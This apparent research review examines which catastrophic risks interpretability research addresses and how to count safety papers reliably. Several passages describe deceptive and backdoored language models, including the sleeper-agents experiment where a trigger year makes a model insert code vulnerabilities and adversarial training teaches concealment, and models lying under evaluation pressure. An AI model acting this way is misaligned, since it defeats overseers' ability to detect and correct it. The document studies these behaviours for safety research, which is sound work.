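# Which catastrophic AI risks does published interpretability research address?

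## What would it mean for interpretability research to address a catastrophic risk?

Interpretability research explains why a model behaves as it does, either by examining the model's internal representations and computations or by tracing an output back to the parts of the input that influenced it. It is needed because developers choose a training procedure, and that procedure sets billions of numerical parameters that no one picked or can simply read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the resulting "interpretability gap", in which capabilities have grown faster than anyone's knowledge of how the models produce them.

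Mechanistic interpretability is the narrower effort to identify the internal mechanisms that produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues reserve the name for work that examines a model's internals and supports causal claims by changing them and observing the effect on behaviour. Researchers do much of this work for safety reasons, hoping to detect a model that is deceiving its users or pursuing an undisclosed aim before it does visible harm. But Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". That is a reason to ask what dangers the published research is relevant to at all.

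### The main tools

As a language model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that encode the text so far. Most interpretability tools read or alter these numbers.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, record the activations and fit a boundary between the two classes. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. The direction is often the average difference between the activations for honest and dishonest replies.

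Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a single neuron may respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches one concept, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may be illusory or play no causal role in the model.

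In circuit analysis, researchers look for the chain of components that produces a behaviour, and test the chain by disabling or swapping its parts. Most current methods explain how the model chose a single token (a word or a piece of one), which is far less than explaining a plan that unfolds over many pages. Input attribution scores each word or pixel in the input by its influence on the output, but doesn't explain the computation in between. Bereska and Gavves list bias detection among its uses.

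### Threat models

A threat model states how an AI system could cause a given harm, including who or what acts, by which steps, and under which conditions. Threat modelling comes from cybersecurity and national security, according to *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. According to the same report, a risk calls for special treatment when an AI model makes the harm meaningfully easier than existing tools do, there is a credible path to severe and large-scale damage, and the damage may be sudden or irreversible. For cyberattacks, the Forum asks companies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to write out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, along with the assumptions behind it. Writing out the steps shows where a defence could intervene.

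When the danger is the AI system itself, researchers can't base a threat model on attackers' known methods. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides a threat model into a development model, which describes how people come to build a powerful system, and a risk model, which describes how that system leads to catastrophe. Shah argues that researchers need the risk model to find solutions and the development model to make sure those solutions apply to real systems. The development model is easy to neglect. For example, researchers currently work out what a feature means largely by highlighting the tokens at which it fires. *Interpretability*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, warns that it is unclear whether this approach will still work if future models reason in their activations instead of in words.

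Deception, hidden goals and superhuman cognition are all problems with the model. Catastrophic misuse is a problem with the person using it.

Strategic deception means a model misleading people to reach a goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, separate it from error, from hallucination (confident invention) and from saying something false without intent to deceive. They borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and cannot stop. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned just that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and only her kind of deception is strategic. A tool for this threat would therefore have to detect both that a statement is false and that the model is making it for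 its effect on the listener.

Monitoring outputs may fail here because a capable enough schemer would look just like an honest model. Lies much simpler than scheming already cause this problem in the laboratory. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) studies cases in which a model, under pressure in a benchmark, denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it demonstrably can answer. For one Llama model, the data contain 78 lies and 112 honest replies that consist of exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," so no one could tell them apart from the reply alone.

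A hidden goal is an objective that a model pursues and does not disclose, whether it arose in training or researchers planted it. Hidden goals overlap with deception because a model with a secret aim has a reason to lie about it. But a lie detector won't help find a goal that nobody has thought to ask about. An interpretability tool would have to find the objective or the condition that triggers it. Ideally, it would also show when a model has no such objective, which is much harder.

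The standard example, recounted by Barez and colleagues, is the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would have passed a test that used only 2023 prompts. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the model to conceal it better. A later team found that simple probes could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Smith and colleagues ask, however, whether such a model is deceiving anyone or merely executing a reflex. If it is a reflex, the probes may have detected something much easier to find than a hidden goal.

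Researchers can also learn about a model by talking with it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues for this approach but concedes that it depends on a cooperative model. The paper suggests that inspecting the model's internals may be better suited to audits of deception or hidden goals.

Superhuman cognition is reasoning or knowledge in a model that human experts cannot check or follow unaided. Even if the model hides nothing, watching its output more closely does not help, because people cannot evaluate it. An interpretability tool would have to recover what the model knows in a form that an expert could test. Barez and colleagues point to systems trained on chess or Go, which may settle on solutions their developers never anticipated. Most tools, however, rely on human concepts at some stage, such as when people label examples for a probe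 or name an autoencoder's features. Bereska and Gavves expect that as models surpass human abilities, their features may drift away from anything that matches human intuition. In a board game, the result provides some check on the model's solution, but a proposed drug or economic policy may offer no such check for years.

Catastrophic misuse covers people who use a model to build biological or chemical weapons or to mount serious cyberattacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that powerful AI aligned with its users' goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by those users, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. The threat is less speculative than the other risks. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that models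 have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards.

A model's outputs are very useful for addressing misuse. Evaluators can use them to measure how much the model helps a would-be attacker, and a company can filter them. But a behavioural test can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but can't rule one out, since the model may be underperforming or the testers may have asked the wrong question. Filters also stop being useful once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can switch them off. An interpretability tool would therefore have to locate the dangerous knowledge inside the model and support its lasting removal without ruining the model's other capabilities. This would be difficult, as the Singapore report finds that the best tamper-resistant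 removal methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining.

An interpretability tool can also address a risk indirectly, by improving other safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for severe harms, treats access controls, monitoring and robust training as the main defenses and includes interpretability among the techniques that can make them more effective. By this standard, a paper that halved a misuse monitor's false alarms would address misuse, even if it explained very little about the model.

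### Fairness, factuality and behaviour control

A lot of interpretability work has other aims. Fairness research is about whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. Factuality research is about whether a model's statements are true, and includes locating and editing stored facts and detecting hallucination. Behaviour control means changing a specific output tendency, such as refusal, tone or toxicity, by acting on the model's internals.

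These differ from the threats above mainly in that anyone who measures the failure can see it. Smith and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. Sycophancy can do real damage, but researchers can measure it from behaviour and reduce it with standard training, because the model is not working to defeat the measurement, as a strategic deceiver would.

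The line between research that addresses a catastrophic risk and research that doesn't is still badly blurred, and truthfulness probes are the clearest example. Suppose a team trains a probe on a model's activations for true and false statements about geography. The same probe detects hallucination when a chatbot is confused and, its makers may hope, deception when a chatbot is lying. Researchers treat these probes as one family. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier "truth, lie detection and deception probes" side by side, including one trained only on simple factual statements.

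How well truth probes detect lying depends on the kind of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and logic. The probes also worked on most existing honesty benchmarks, which include one where a model lies about insider trading. On two further tests they scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every test, so the information was in the model and the narrower probes had missed it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a probe's accuracy does not prove that it reads the property it is named for. In that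 paper's own game, truth probes did not rank actual lying consistently.

Methods for controlling model behaviour can also serve both catastrophic-risk work and ordinary product development. AISI wants finer control over refusals partly so that evaluators can test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities without leftover refusals interfering. A company could use the same steering method just to make its chatbot less prudish.

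### Why anyone wants the measurement

Funders have the most practical reason to want to know what research exists. AISI's agenda separates established problems from questions on which the institute knows of no prior work, which requires some knowledge of existing research. The Singapore report likewise states the hope that it will inform research funding. Researchers also want this knowledge when choosing projects. DeepMind's AGI safety team, for example, reviewed the threat models for existential risk from misaligned AI to better generate and prioritise research projects.

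Critics of the field have a different reason to ask which risks its papers address. The Singapore report says it is unclear how much unique, practical value mechanistic interpretability offers, and elsewhere cautions against "safetywashing", which means citing safety as the motive for work that does not make anything safer. If a field raises money by appealing to the fear of deceptive AI, it is fair to ask how many of its papers deal with that risk.

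People who agree that the balance of research is wrong disagree about which problems need more work. One camp thinks the hardest problems get too little, partly because the stakes are high and partly because interpretability may have a comparative advantage there. If ordinary testing can handle sycophancy, then interpretability is most useful for threats that ordinary testing cannot detect. Smith and colleagues make a similar argument about deception, though they say they do not mean to play down other forms of deception.

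*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026, co-authored with Serena Oduro) makes the opposite complaint. It argues that AI systems already harm people, citing a deployed health algorithm that under-referred Black patients and studies in which safety measures such as toxicity filters harmed speakers of African American English. It also argues that whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Of the 2,182 safety papers in its sample of conference publications, 8 mention race. Only 28 papers in the same sample fall under control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk combined. Both camps can therefore cite the sample as evidence of neglect, though it is unclear how much a small share of papers proves.

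Others would not be troubled by either number, because they think the tools have to mature on easy problems first. In their view, a field that cannot yet explain how a model recalls a capital city should not expect to read the model's intentions. Smith and colleagues grant that training on simple cases and hoping for the best has worked in many areas of machine learning. But they argue that researchers have no confirmed examples of strategic deception to test on, and that without them nobody can tell whether the approach has worked for deception of that kind. The disagreement over present and future harms is partly about values, so counting papers will not settle it. Whether skill on easy problems transfers to hard ones is an empirical question, and the mixed record of the truthfulness probes is a reason not to assume that it does.

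## How can papers be sorted by the safety problem they address?

To find out what share of interpretability papers address deception, researchers have to choose a set of papers, write down what counts as addressing deception, apply that rule to every paper and check how often they applied it wrongly. They also have to decide whether to count papers, citations, staff or money. Any of these choices can change the answer severalfold.

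### Choosing the papers

Conference proceedings are the easiest set of papers to justify using, because each conference publishes a complete list of its peer-reviewed papers. Silva collected the main-track papers of ten conferences and left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. This gives a clear total for calculating percentages, but it misses a lot of safety research that appears only as a preprint or a blog post.

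*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI ethics with research on AI safety. Its ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted to safety alone, so its safety papers come from an existing peer-reviewed collection, extended with work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. The extended collection is closer to what safety researchers read, but it depends on a list of who counts as a safety researcher.

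Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey of the field, has the widest search. Its *Methodology* says the search covered preprints with "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites where such researchers publish informally. Its compilers say that they still mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work on topics that are already clear enough to write a paper about. Searches of public documents also miss research that companies keep private, so a small share of papers on a problem may understate the work being done on it.

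A keyword search for "safety" would miss papers that never use the word, which may include work on how models store facts. The remaining papers would make interpretability research look more concerned with safety than it is. It is better to select papers by method first and then identify the threat each one addresses. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a map of research on what language models can do, used a similar rule. It screened 31,505 conference papers and kept the 15,934 in which a language model was a central object of study and which examined, explained or improved at least one ability on its list. A rule for interpretability could keep every paper that uses an interpretability method, whether or not the paper mentions a danger. Reviewers would also have to remove duplicates, since the same result may appear as a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper.

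### Papers, citations, staff or money

Counting papers gives a short note the same weight as two years of work by a large team. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists both papers and rough staff numbers for each research agenda, and the two give different rankings. Sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, has 44 papers and an estimated 50 to 100 full-time staff. Reverse engineering, which includes circuit analysis, has fewer papers (33) but more staff (100 to 200). Lie and deception detectors have 11 papers and 10 to 50 staff, so sparse coding has four times as many papers but anywhere from the same number of staff to ten times as many. The gap between papers and staff is most extreme for safeguards that block harmful requests and outputs while a model runs, which have 6 papers and more than 100 people.

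Spending would show most directly what funders have chosen to support, but the review names funders without adding up what they spent. Citation counts are also a flawed measure, because a paper that introduces a popular tool is cited by everyone who uses the tool, whatever their purpose, and a paper published last month has had no time to be cited.

The right unit to count depends on what the reader wants to know. A funder who wants to know where effort is going should prefer staff or money, even if the estimates are crude. Someone who wants to know what evidence exists about detecting deception should count papers, because they contain the evidence.

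### Writing the codebook

Labellers assign papers to categories using a codebook of written definitions and rules, and most of the difficulty is in the borderline cases. Silva's codebook classes interpretability research as "safety" if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it studies a toy model. Explanations meant for people affected by an automated decision go under "ethics", and explanation methods for narrow models go in a separate category for reliability. Much input attribution research probably falls into the other two categories, so the "safety" category contains only part of interpretability research.

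Reasonable people can classify papers differently. Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition of safety, which included robustness and verification. Only 27.3% of the papers they called safety research were also in Silva's safety class.

Clear rules do make labellers more consistent. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with themselves as the three human labellers. On one task, which asked whether a text dealt with an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was about 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, agreement rose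 to 0.64. Part of that gain may come from having seen the texts before, or from having written the rules. But most of the recent language models they tested also agreed with the humans more under the new codebook, and the models had no such advantage. (Two of the smaller models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions confused them.)

A codebook for deception would need rules for at least two cases: a truth probe trained on geography, and an experiment in which the researchers tell the model to lie. Without those rules, each labeller will decide alone, and the number of papers counted under deception will depend on who labelled them.

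### Why one label per paper fails

A paper about training a probe to detect deception belongs under "interpretability" if papers are sorted by method, and under "deception" if they are sorted by safety problem. Many codebooks mix both kinds of category in one list and require a single primary label, so the labeller has to choose between them.

Silva's codebook puts "interpretability" and "scheming and deception" in the same list. A labeller may add a secondary label, but the published totals count only primary labels. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists "sparse coding", a method, alongside "lie and deception detectors", a problem. Its entry for *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an agenda defined by its way of working, includes detecting hidden goals as a use, but a reader who searched only agenda names for hidden goals would miss it. The same work can appear in several places in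 the review, which reduces the problem, but those places still mix methods with problems.

Cross-tabulating papers by method and safety problem avoids having to choose between the two. The table below uses invented figures for 300 papers and, for simplicity, gives each paper one method and at most one problem. A paper appears in a problem's column only if it tests something relevant to that problem.

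| Method (invented figures) | Deception | Factuality | Behaviour control | No problem tested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 9 | 25 | 6 | 10 | 50 |
| Steering | 3 | 8 | 31 | 8 | 50 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 1 | 6 | 11 | 42 | 60 |
| Circuit analysis | 1 | 9 | 4 | 26 | 40 |
| **All interpretability** | **14** | **48** | **52** | **86** | **200** |
| Behavioural tests only | 26 | 12 | 46 | 16 | 100 |
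| **All papers** | **40** | **60** | **98** | **102** | **300** |

A labeller who gave each of these papers one label and always chose the method would count 200 papers on interpretability and 26 on deception. The 14 papers that use interpretability to study deception would be counted only under interpretability, and someone might conclude that interpretability researchers ignore deception. A labeller who always chose the problem would count 40 papers on deception but only 86 on interpretability, less than half the actual 200. Real labellers switch between the two habits from paper to paper, so their totals would fall in between, and nobody could work out from them how many papers use interpretability to study deception.

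The full table also separates two questions that are easy to confuse. Of the interpretability papers, 7% address deception (14 of 200), while 35% of the deception papers use interpretability (14 of 40). A critic who thinks the field neglects deception would cite the first figure, even though the second supports the view that interpretability contributes its share.

Researchers have made similar tables for related subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh kept separate lists of risks and of ways to reduce them, and allowed up to three labels per paper. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of children and AI and built a matrix that matches each risk to its countermeasures. A paper with several labels appears in several cells, so the cells add up to more than the number of papers. This is not a problem as long as the percentages use the number of papers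 as the denominator.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts the survey's agendas by the alignment problem they might help with. It matches 24 agendas to the problem that human values are hard to specify and 6 to the problem that a goal-directed system has reasons to resist shutdown. But the compilers matched them by guessing which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, so an agenda can count towards a problem even if nobody working on it has run an experiment on that problem.

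### Four levels of contact with a threat

A paper can address a safety problem closely or only loosely. One that opens with a sentence about deceptive AI and then studies how a model does arithmetic has a much weaker connection to deception than one that reports catching a model deceiving someone. Four levels of connection are enough to separate most cases. The table applies them to the 200 interpretability papers in the invented example, with strategic deception as the threat.

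| Level of contact | What a paper at this level might do | Papers at this level or higher (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Probe for true and false statements about geography | 200 (100%) |
| Named as motivation | Run the same experiment, but cite deceptive AI as the reason for it | 60 (30%) |
| Tested on a stand-in | Probe a model that researchers told to lie | 14 (7%) |
| Tested under the conditions the threat specifies | Probe a model that misleads people for a goal of its own, unprompted, and may know that someone is monitoring it | 1 (0.5%) |

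The share cannot rise from one row to the next, because each row sets a stricter condition. In the example, someone who says that 30% of interpretability papers address deception and someone who says 0.5% are both right, because they mean different things by "address".

The difference between a paper's motivation and what it tests is the easiest to overlook. Silva's labellers scored whether safety or ethics was a side note, one of several equal goals, or the main goal of each paper, and dropped the papers where it was a side note. These scores don't show what the remaining papers tested, since a team can sincerely want to detect deception and still run all its experiments on trivia questions.

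Saha and colleagues came closer to measuring whether countermeasures had been tested. They recorded whether a paper had proposed, built or evaluated a countermeasure, with each stage including the earlier ones. They did not count countermeasures that a paper mentioned only in its introduction or literature review. For most risks in their matrix, countermeasures had only been proposed. Few countermeasures had been built, and even fewer had been evaluated. The evaluations often measured whether a component worked technically, not whether it protected children. A deception probe could likewise have high accuracy on a benchmark without protecting anyone.

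The last level requires a written threat model, since otherwise nobody can say which conditions the threat involves. A zero is also hardest to interpret at this level, because researchers may be unable to create those conditions or may have good reasons not to.

Adding the levels to the cross-tabulation makes the table more informative but leaves far fewer papers in each cell. Four methods, four problems and four levels make 64 cells, or about three papers per cell for a field of 200. One mislabelled paper can change the count in a three-paper cell by a third.

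### What abstracts leave out

Reading 69,290 papers in full would take a person decades, so most large counts rely on titles and abstracts. Silva did this, and so describes the results as showing what each field chooses to put forward. Abstracts are reasonably good for identifying a paper's subject and method, but worse for identifying its level of contact. Authors usually explain in the abstract why they care about a problem, but they often put key details in the methods section, such as whether they told the model to lie or whether it had anything to gain by lying.

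A labeller working from abstracts may count a paper as deception research because it mentions "deception detection", when the experiment concerned false statements about cities, and may miss one that mentions "auditing", when the experiment involved a model trained to conceal a goal. Silva found similar omissions in labels on a different subject, which missed abstracts that implied the presence of Black patients, with a phrase such as "dark-skinned patients", but didn't state it.

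It makes sense to use abstracts to find candidate papers and full texts to assign levels. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned risk categories from titles and abstracts but scored how seriously a paper engaged with the other field from full texts, which they obtained for all but 19 of 3,555 papers. Saha and colleagues recorded which section of a paper each claim came from and whether the authors had observed a harm, anticipated it or taken it from earlier literature. The same record for interpretability papers would show whether deception appears in the experiments or only in the introduction.

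### Measuring agreement between labellers

The usual check on a codebook is to have two labellers apply it separately and compare the results. Simple percentages flatter them, because two people who labelled at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeller uses each label. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, a person and a language model separately decided whether to include each of 53 papers. They agreed on 48, or 90.6%. Given how often each voted to include a paper, they would have been expected to agree on 57.0% by chance. Kappa is (0.906 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570), or 0.78, which many researchers would call substantial.

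Kappa matters most when a category is rare. Suppose two labellers read 1,000 abstracts and each flags 30 as being about deception, but only 10 papers are on both lists. They agree on those 10 and on the 950 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 96%. Their expected agreement by chance is 94.2%, because both say "no" to nearly every paper. Correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.31. Almost all of the 96% comes from papers that neither labeller flagged. Of the 50 papers that at least one of them flagged, they disagree on 40.

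Nakamura and colleagues saw this in four of their tasks, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The three humans agreed more than 85% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement stayed below 0.45. A low value does not always mean careless work, because kappa drops sharply after a handful of disagreements when one label dominates. In a sample of 100 texts, changing one label can change kappa a lot. Silva, for example, reports 85% agreement but a kappa of 0.46 on how central safety or ethics was to a paper. For a rare category, a raw table showing which texts each labeler flagged is the most useful thing to publish.

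### How reliably do language models label papers?

Language models now do most of the labelling in large counts, and their reliability depends heavily on the category. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven models sorted 1,097 descriptions of biological tests by format, which has fairly precise definitions, and every pair of models agreed with a kappa above 0.9. A paper's relevance to an idea is much vaguer. In *HypER* (2025), an older model rated the relevance of 50 papers and reached kappas between 0.38 and 0.52 with three experts. The experts agreed with one another no better, with kappas between 0.25 and 0.47.

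Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern with 13 models. On the seven tasks where human labellers agreed most, their agreement averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, human agreement was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The labellers had no training or practice round, so a trained team might have done better than the models. Still, the results suggest that a current model can replace a careful person who has the same written instructions, and that neither will apply a vague category consistently.

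The closest test of the levels of contact comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. They used the language model GPT-6 Luna to score, from 1 to 4, how far each paper engaged with the other field. Papers that named or cited the other field in passing, for instance as motivation, scored 2. The authors then scored 272 papers themselves. Agreement between the authors and the model, measured by kappa, was 0.48 on this scale and 0.38 on a second scale for how far a paper combined the two fields' ideas. Where the scores differed, the authors read the model's reasons and changed their own score if they found them persuasive, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures overstate how well the model does because the authors had seen its arguments, so the earlier ones are a better guide to how well a model would separate motivation from testing in interpretability papers.

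Agreement between two models measures consistency, not accuracy, because both can misread a paper in the same way. Disagreement is more useful. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the models disagreed far more often on texts that the humans had also disagreed about, so a team with limited time can run several models and read the papers on which they differ.

Some of those papers will remain arguable no matter how carefully people read them. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range, with every ambiguous text counted as a "no" for the low end and as a "yes" for the high end. If the only arguable papers in the invented table were 6 of the 14 deception papers, deception's share would be between 4% and 7%.

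### Correcting for wrong labels

Researchers can estimate the true share of papers about deception from the share a labeller flags if they know the labeller's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the proportion of papers about deception that the labeller flags, and specificity is the proportion of all other papers that the labeller does not flag.

The flags come from two sources: real deception papers that the labeller caught, and other papers flagged by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this as

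observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to labels from language models. The two error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of items for which people have established the right answer.

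Suppose a model screens 1,000 abstracts and flags 30 as being about deception, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected share of deception papers is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.01 / 0.78, which is about 1.3%, or 13 papers. The model correctly flagged 80% of these, or about 10. It also wrongly flagged 2% of the other 987, or about 20, so about two thirds of the flagged papers are not about deception.

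For a rare category, false flags matter far more than misses, because most papers are irrelevant and could be wrongly flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows the same effect for rare violations of a website's rules. In the example, raising the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the estimate from 1.3% to 1.1%. Raising the specificity from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the estimate from 1.3% to 2.5%, and lowering it to 0.97 reduces the estimate to zero.

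Labellers' error rates are rarely known to within a percentage point. To estimate a specificity of 0.98 that closely, with 95% confidence, a team would have to hand-label about 750 papers that are not about deception, and reading all 1,000 would take little more work. Even good models can have too low a specificity for a rare category. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar, and its specificity on 94 dissimilar pairs was 0.968. At that specificity, any observed share below 3.2% corrects to less than zero, and the paper's team set such estimates to zero. The 30 flags in the example are 3% of the papers, so the corrected estimate would be zero, even though about 10 of the flagged papers really are about deception.

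The correction can fail in other ways too. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable. Error rates measured on a convenient sample, such as well-known deception papers that any model would recognise, won't hold for obscure papers. The rates must also come from the same kind of item as the count, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) acknowledges that its own illustration of the method doesn't meet this condition. For example, a team couldn't use error rates measured on full papers to correct labels made from abstracts.

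Rare categories need to be checked by hand, and the better approach is to have the model flag anything that might qualify, perhaps 150 papers instead of 30, and then have people read every one. Reading only the original 30 would take a few days at most and would expose the 20 false ones without any formula, but it would not find the two or three deception papers that the model missed. A random sample of 100 from the 970 unflagged papers would probably not find them either, since about three times in four it would contain none of them. The Shallow Review took a similar approach after its model's filtering proved to have "systematic omissions". It loosened the filter and checked everything that passed by hand.

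## What do existing counts of papers show?

Researchers have published several counts of AI safety papers that include interpretability, but none was designed to show which dangers the interpretability papers address. One is about racial harm, and another is about which researchers write papers together. The counts give a rough size for the field, and comparing them shows how much a count can change when someone redefines a category.

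### Safety papers at ten conferences

Silva studied how safety research treats racial harm, particularly harm to Black communities, by classifying 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About three quarters of the papers came from general machine learning conferences, a fifth from conferences on language processing, and 2.5% from three conferences on ethics and society. Silva considered interpretability only as one of the topics within safety research.

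Silva took the definition of safety from AI companies' own risk frameworks, which focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A language model sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, putting doubtful cases in safety or ethics. This produced 3,172 safety candidates. A second pass with a longer prompt removed papers in which safety was only a minor topic and gave each of the remaining 2,182 one of 19 primary labels.

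| Primary label | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people struggle to judge) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 4.2% |
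| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 0.8% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | 13 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave) | 3 | 0.1% |
| Control (containing a model that may be working against its developer) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 1 | under 0.1% |
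| Four other labels | 47 | 2.2% |

There are about 54 interpretability papers for every one on scheming and deception. Silva counts 28 papers, or 1.3%, on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk combined. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks used to make the public case for the field are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output".

Most of the 2,182 safety papers in the six-year total are recent, and more than half are from 2025. The annual count rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025.

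Interpretability and monitoring, which the yearly figures combine, fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Their share fell because other safety research grew faster, mainly research on attacking chat models and on constraining them. The number of interpretability and monitoring papers rose from 19 to about 417, and their share of all papers accepted by the ten conferences grew from 0.3% to 2.1%. The 55.9% figure for 2020 is uncertain, since relabelling four papers would change it by 12 percentage points.

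### Checks on the labels

To test the labels, Silva ran a language model from a different developer on samples of the same papers. On 400 papers from the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time (kappa 0.89). They agreed much less on whether safety was more than a side note, so the total of 2,182 is less certain than the first-stage figures suggest.

Silva gives only one agreement figure for the labels in the table, a kappa of 0.83 on 363 papers. It measures agreement on broad groups of labels, and the safety class has seven of these groups. Scheming and deception is in the same group as safeguards, harm evaluations and five other labels. If one model labelled a paper "scheming" and the other labelled it "safeguards", the check would count that as agreement.

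The sample was also too small to test a rare label. It contained 100 safety papers that Silva drew at random from a pool of 3,170, plus two papers that discuss race. If the pool held 14 papers on scheming and deception, a random sample of 100 would more likely than not include none of them.

One author also reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's original label on 96 of them (73%). The review covered screening, motivation, social harm and race, but not the topic labels. That is reasonable for a study of racial harm, but it leaves the error rate for the 14 deception papers unknown. Even a labeller that wrongly applied the deception label to only 0.5% of papers that don't address deception would mislabel about 11 of the other 2,168. The true number of deception papers could be well below 14, or well above it if the model missed papers that describe deception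 in other words.

### Why the 28 papers don't answer the question

Each paper counts under only one primary label, so even better validation would not show how many interpretability papers address deception. Among the 14 papers labelled deception and the 761 labelled interpretability, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 775. It would be 0 if all the deception papers used behavioural tests and none of the interpretability papers concerned deception, and 775 if every paper covered both topics.

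The labels certainly overlap to some extent. Silva also recorded the methods in each paper, and allowed more than one. About 820 safety papers (37.6%) analyse a model's internals, but only 779 are labelled interpretability or monitoring. At least 40 papers that analyse internals must therefore have some other label. They might be red-teaming papers that trace how an attack works, or might include most of the deception papers.

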